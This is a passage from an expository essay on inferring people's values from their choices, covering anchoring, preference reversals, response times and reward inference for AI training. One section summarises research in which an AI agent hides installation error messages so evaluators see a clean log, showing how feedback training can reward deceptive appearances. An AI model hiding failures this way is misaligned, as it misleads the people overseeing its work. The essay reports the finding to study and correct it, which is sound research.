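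The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the right account of a person takes a single character. The proof therefore covers only languages in which simple operations, such as putting in a minus sign, make a program only slightly longer. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any account we would find reasonable is much longer than the absurd ones, because it has to include how strong each bias is and in which situations it applies. Even if this is false, we still can't use simplicity to choose between a person and their twin.

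Nobody believes in the perfect minimiser, but people's choices alone can't rule it out. Rejecting it requires a normative assumption, Armstrong and Mindermann's term for an assumption about what people value or how well they choose that can't be learned from observing behaviour. People often agree about one another's mistakes, so they must share some of these assumptions. But neither account of the smoker is absurd, and people may well disagree about which assumption to make.

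### Trusting some choices more than others

An observer can assume that people choose well in certain situations, infer their values from those choices, and treat conflicting choices elsewhere as mistakes. For example, she might trust what a smoker decides in the evening about the next day's cigarettes. If he decides against them and then buys them in the morning, she would count the purchase as a mistake.

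*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same idea to beliefs, noting that behaviour can help reveal them when an observer already knows the reward. For example, a server in a match gets 1 for winning the game and 0 otherwise. Other researchers have tried to learn the planner from data before inferring the reward function, but Skalse and Abate report that this ran into significant practical difficulties.

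The hard part is deciding which choices to trust. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) discuss someone who chooses one option in advance and another when the moment comes. One might trust the earlier choice because it is free of temptation, or equally the later one because people properly appreciate a reward only when it is in front of them. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that "choice patterns alone cannot resolve that controversy".

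### Modelling a particular bias

Another approach is to describe a bias precisely and estimate it together with the person's values. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulated biased choosers to test how much this matters. The inferred rewards were far less accurate when the observer treated the choosers as merely noisy than when it knew their biases.

In one example, a short-sighted chooser heads for a nearby reward because they can't see a more distant one. An observer who assumes the chooser saw both will conclude that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one. If the observer instead knows how far ahead the chooser looks, they will conclude nothing about the distant reward, and can then find a task that reveals how large that reward is.

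Choices can also show that a model of a bias is wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) gives a set of inequalities, much like Afriat's, that hold if and only if the choices fit someone who weighs the benefit of better information against the cost of the attention needed to get it. When the inequalities hold, they also give a range of possible utilities and attention costs.

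If the inequalities fail, no combination of utilities and attention costs of this kind explains the choices. But satisfying them supports only the combination, not the utilities alone, because the twin with opposite values and an opposite planner would make the same choices. If the person has a bias that the model leaves out, the fitting procedure may also record that bias as something they value.

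### When the question shapes the answer

These approaches assume that people have values before anyone asks about them. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported experiments that cast doubt on this. Participants compared two bets, one with a high chance of a modest prize and the other with a low chance of a large prize. Many chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one, a pattern psychologists call preference reversal.

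Suppose the safer bet is a 90 per cent chance of $4 and the riskier one is a 30 per cent chance of $12. Someone chooses the safer bet, but says it is worth $3.50 to them and the riskier one $5. If both answers come from a single ranking, that ranking contains a cycle. The person prefers the safer bet to the riskier one, values the riskier one the same as $5, prefers $5 to $3.50, and values $3.50 the same as the safer bet. An experimenter who used only choices or only prices might see perfect consistency, but the two methods would give opposite rankings of the bets.

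Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec found a different pattern in 2003, which they called coherent arbitrariness. As Armstrong and Mindermann describe the result, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods such as wine and chocolate. The overall level of their offers was arbitrary, but people still generally offered more for the better of two similar goods.

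Bernheim and Rangel model this with a utility function whose weights depend on the anchor, which is the irrelevant number that people see first. As an example, let a person's utility be

ln(money) + d × ln(chocolate)

where a low anchor sets d to ¼ and a high anchor sets it to 1. With $10 to spend and chocolate at $1 a bar, the person keeps $8 and buys two bars after a low anchor, but keeps $5 and buys five bars after a high one. If the anchor never changes, they will satisfy GARP on any number of budgets. A perfect efficiency index therefore doesn't show that the measured preference would survive a different anchor.

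*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) goes further and argues that preferences don't cause behaviour at all. It argues that people construct them in each situation from memories, social context and their sense of who they are, and that this explains the same behaviour as theories of utility with fewer assumptions. But simplicity is a poor guide here, because it would also favour Armstrong and Mindermann's account of a person who values nothing. Coherent arbitrariness gives some support to both sides, since the anchor moved the prices but left much of their order unchanged.

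### The last apple

Changing a choice when the menu changes isn't always a mistake. The economist Amartya Sen gave the example of a polite guest who takes an apple from a bowl of two but takes nothing if the bowl holds only one. An analyst who describes the options as "an apple" and "nothing" will see the guest's ranking reverse when the second apple is added, so no fixed ranking of those options can explain both choices.

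The guest would like an apple but doesn't want to take the last one. If the analyst treats "the last apple" and "an apple when another is left" as different options, the contradiction disappears. The apparent violation came from a value the analyst had left out.

This repair is easy to overuse, though. Bernheim and Rangel point out that if every feature of a situation counts as part of the options, each option is available in only one decision. Choices could then never conflict, but they also couldn't guide any other decision.

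They suggest asking what would change if someone else made the decision for the person. The colour of a car means the same to the person whoever picks it, so it belongs to the option. The moment when the person chooses doesn't keep its meaning if someone else decides, so it belongs to the circumstances of the choice.

Sen's guest is a difficult case for this test. If the host puts the last apple on the guest's plate, the guest hasn't taken it and can eat it without being rude. The test would therefore treat politeness as a circumstance of the choice, even though politeness is what the guest cares about. The test works well for anchors, but it can discard values that concern a person's own conduct.

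### Keeping only the rankings that survive

Bernheim and Rangel's own proposal is to respect a person's choices wherever they agree, rather than try to find the values behind them. A frame, which they call an ancillary condition, is a feature of the situation, such as an anchor or a default option, that may affect a choice but that the analyst considers irrelevant to what is good for the person. Their rule ranks x above y if the person never chooses y when x is available, in any frame and from any menu. If the person sometimes chooses each when the other is available, the rule leaves them unranked.

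In the example with chocolate, the rule gives these results, with bundles written as (dollars, bars).

| Options | Choice after a low anchor | Choice after a high anchor | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| (8,2) and (9,1) | (8,2) | (8,2) | (8,2) is better |
| (5,5) and (2,8) | (5,5) | (5,5) | (5,5) is better |
| (8,2) and (5,5) | (8,2) | (5,5) | None |

Anchors in between lead to bundles between (8,2) and (5,5), so the rule gives no basis for recommending one part of that range over another. A weaker anchor that moved d only between 0.8 and 1 would narrow that range to bundles between about (5.6, 4.4) and (5,5).

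Bernheim and Rangel prove that their rule never produces a cycle of strict rankings, as long as the data include a choice from every finite menu. The person in the earlier example chose (8,1) over (6,6), (6,6) over (4,10), and (4,10) over (8,1). If they choose (8,1) when all three are available, the rule ranks (8,1) above (6,6) and (6,6) above (4,10) but leaves (8,1) and (4,10) unranked. If the experimenter had offered only pairs, the rule would have produced a cycle.

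They also prove that no other rule can rank more options without overruling something the person chose. This is a strong reason to use their rule, but it will rank hardly any options if enough frames affect people's choices. It doesn't rank an apple against nothing for Sen's guest, or strawberry jam against no jam for a shopper who buys the jam when it is the only flavour on offer but buys nothing when there are thirty.

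An analyst can recover some of them by ignoring frames that confuse or manipulate people. Bernheim and Rangel allow this but want a separate justification for each exclusion, which adds another normative assumption. Excluding frames also can't correct a mistake that people make in every frame. If the smoker buys cigarettes no matter how they are presented, the rule ranks smoking above not smoking.

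### What response times add

How people make a choice is also evidence about their values. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who bets against Bob either because she wants his money or because she expects to lose and wants to flatter him. An observer who could see how Alice decides might find her calculating the odds from her own cards, which suggests that she wants the money. But the observer would need to know what each step in Alice's head means, and working that out for a human brain is itself a hard problem.

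The time a person takes to answer is much easier to record. People usually decide faster when one option is much better than the other. In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) use this pattern to show that response times can reveal a preference when choices alone can't.

Suppose a person's liking for two options, x and y, varies from moment to moment. Let v be the utility of x minus the utility of y at the moment of choice. The person chooses x whenever v is positive, and prefers x overall if the average of v is positive. Someone who chooses x more than half the time may still prefer y overall, because v might be slightly positive on most occasions and very negative on the rest.

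Alós-Ferrer and colleagues describe someone choosing between a sure $1 and a 5 per cent chance of $20. The person's attitude to risk varies, and they take the dollar 60 per cent of the time. Yet the lottery gives them higher utility on average, because they like it a great deal when they feel adventurous. An observer who assumes that the noise is symmetric will wrongly conclude that they prefer the dollar.

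Response times help because they carry information about the size of v. If larger differences lead to faster answers, then for every time limit t there is a number k such that the answers given within t are those where v is above k or below −k. The average of v is

the integral, over all k from 0 upwards, of P(v > k) − P(v < −k)

The first probability is the share of all trials in which the person chooses x within the time limit, and the second is the share in which they choose y. If the first is at least as large as the second at every time limit, the average can't be negative. The observer doesn't need to know how the noise is distributed or exactly how response time depends on v.

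Here are two people who each face the same pair 100 times and choose x 60 times.

| Time limit | First person: x and y | Second person: x and y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 15 and 8 | 15 and 25 |
| 2 seconds | 35 and 22 | 35 and 35 |
| None | 60 and 40 | 60 and 40 |

If the same pattern holds at every time limit in between, the first person prefers x. The second person's fastest answers mostly favour y, so they may prefer y despite choosing x more often. In the lottery example, the fastest answers would all favour the lottery while most answers overall favoured the dollar, so the test would be inconclusive rather than wrong.

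If the noise is symmetric, an observer can use response times to rank two options that the person has never compared. Suppose someone chooses z over x in 80 per cent of trials. The fastest quarter of those choices makes up 20 per cent of all trials, the same share as the trials in which they choose x. By symmetry, v at the cutoff for that quarter is exactly twice the average difference between z and x. The observer can repeat the calculation for z and y, adjusting the percentile to the new choice frequencies. If the cutoff time is shorter for y, the average difference between z and y is larger than the one between z and x, so the person prefers x to y.

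Several methods for training AI systems use the same idea. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that one way of adapting a model to new people can't always work from their choices alone, but can if their response times are included. The paper assumes that a person gathers noisy evidence until the evidence reaches one of two boundaries. Under this assumption, choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, and a rater picks the better answer more than 99 per cent of the time whether the scores differ by 5 or by 10. But the larger difference roughly halves the average decision time, so response times can make comparisons informative even when one answer is much better. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) offers a training method in which small errors in the model of response times don't bias the learned reward.

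For long answers, a rater may spend far more time reading than deciding, which would hide much of this signal. More fundamentally, response time depends on the size of v and not its sign, so the twin with opposite values would take exactly as long over every choice. Response times replace assumptions about random noise, but they don't reveal systematic mistakes. For example, a smoker who reaches for a cigarette at once may have a strong preference or a strong impulse.

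### Evaluators who see part of the outcome

Some mistakes come from missing information. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, consider an AI agent that installs software while a person judges its work from the log. If an installation fails, the agent can hide the error message. The person then sees a clean log and can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never attempted the installation.

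Suppose a failed installation is worth −5 and an untouched computer is worth 0. A person who sees a clean log thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that nothing happened, so they value the log at −0.5. An honest error message reveals the failure, so they value it at −5. The Bradley–Terry model predicts that this person will choose the clean log over the error message 99 per cent of the time, even when both installations failed. A reward model trained on such choices will reward hiding the error.

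Lang and colleagues prove that standard training on this kind of feedback favours whatever looks best to the evaluator. If the resulting behaviour isn't truly the best, the system must be making its results look better than they are, sacrificing real performance to make a good impression (for instance, by filling the log with needless detail), or both. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log.

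If a developer knows what evaluators believe when they see each log, the training procedure can account for those beliefs, which improved performance in small experiments. But some ambiguity may remain. The choices in the example show that a clean log is worth −0.5 on average. This fits an untouched computer worth 0 and a hidden failure worth −5, but it also fits values of −1 and 4, which would make a hidden failure good. The developer can rule out the second pair by assuming that hiding a failure doesn't make it any better, or by showing evaluators what happened.

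### A slightly wrong model of the chooser

No model of human choice is exactly right, so it matters how much a small error in the model affects the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that, in the worst case, a tiny error can make the inferred reward badly wrong. The proof constructs a person whose behaviour departs from the model at exactly the actions in the dataset, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

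Their second result assumes that the evidence for a reward falls away steadily as one moves from the best-fitting reward in any direction. Then

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × error in the model of the person

where c measures how sharply the evidence falls away. Halving the error in the model halves this limit. Small modelling errors also did little harm in their experiments with simulated biases and with real people's behaviour in a video game about landing a spacecraft. They do give a simple navigation problem in which the assumption fails.

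Skalse and Abate reach a more pessimistic conclusion. They ask which modeling errors are harmless for every possible reward function. In the standard noisy model, getting the amount of noise wrong is harmless because it only rescales the rewards. But even a slight error about how much people discount the future, or about how their actions affect the world, can lead to a badly wrong reward function.

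The robot in the corridor shows how this can happen. Its undetectable bonus and penalty could also be 4,500 and 5,000 points, which cancel at a discount factor of 0.9. If the true discount factor is 0.91, they add up to −50, and a robot trained with these rewards would give up a goal worth 10 points. As with small changes in the environment, limiting the size of the rewards would reduce the damage. The result therefore shows the limits of what the data can guarantee, but Hong and colleagues' experiments are better evidence about typical cases.

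Observers can also be wrong about which options a person had. If a shopper buys peanuts because the shop has run out of cashews, an observer who thinks cashews were available will infer a preference for peanuts. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) finds that in the most extreme case, the person's choice is the worst, by their true values, of the options the observer thinks they had, and the observer moves strongly towards inferring the opposite values. Experimenters can largely avoid this problem by setting the options themselves and checking that people have understood them.

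### Changing the frame and keeping the options

An experimenter can test whether a frame matters by keeping the options the same and randomly assigning people to different frames, as in the test of whether anonymity affects giving. She might change the anchor, swap the order of two answers, ask for prices instead of choices, or let some evaluators see the full log.

We can learn little about individuals from the size of the difference between the groups. Suppose 60 per cent of people choose x in one frame and 45 per cent in the other. At least 15 per cent would choose differently in the two frames, but the figure could be as high as 95 per cent, because people who switch in opposite directions cancel out.

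She can narrow this range by adapting the repeated questions that separate stable disagreement from wavering. Some people answer once in each frame, and others answer twice in the same frame. If 35 per cent change their answer when the frame changes and 15 per cent change it when the frame stays the same, the extra 20 points are due to the frame. As before, this works only if people don't remember and repeat their first answer.

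This design can't show which frame led to the mistake. That is easiest to judge when one frame gives people more relevant information. If evaluators reverse their judgement after seeing the hidden error message, few people would defend the first judgement, and the evaluators themselves would probably call it a mistake.

Asking people which answer they stand by is less decisive when the frames contain the same information. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment by Slovic and Amos Tversky on a well-known puzzle about risky choices. Some participants changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of the answers. They may have corrected a mistake or merely responded to another frame.

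A rater's choice can stay the same under every change the experimenter thought to test and still be a mistake. For example, raters who can't spot a false claim may prefer a confident wrong answer regardless of the order of the answers or the size of the text. To discover that mistake, someone has to check the claim and assume that the raters would rather have been told the truth.
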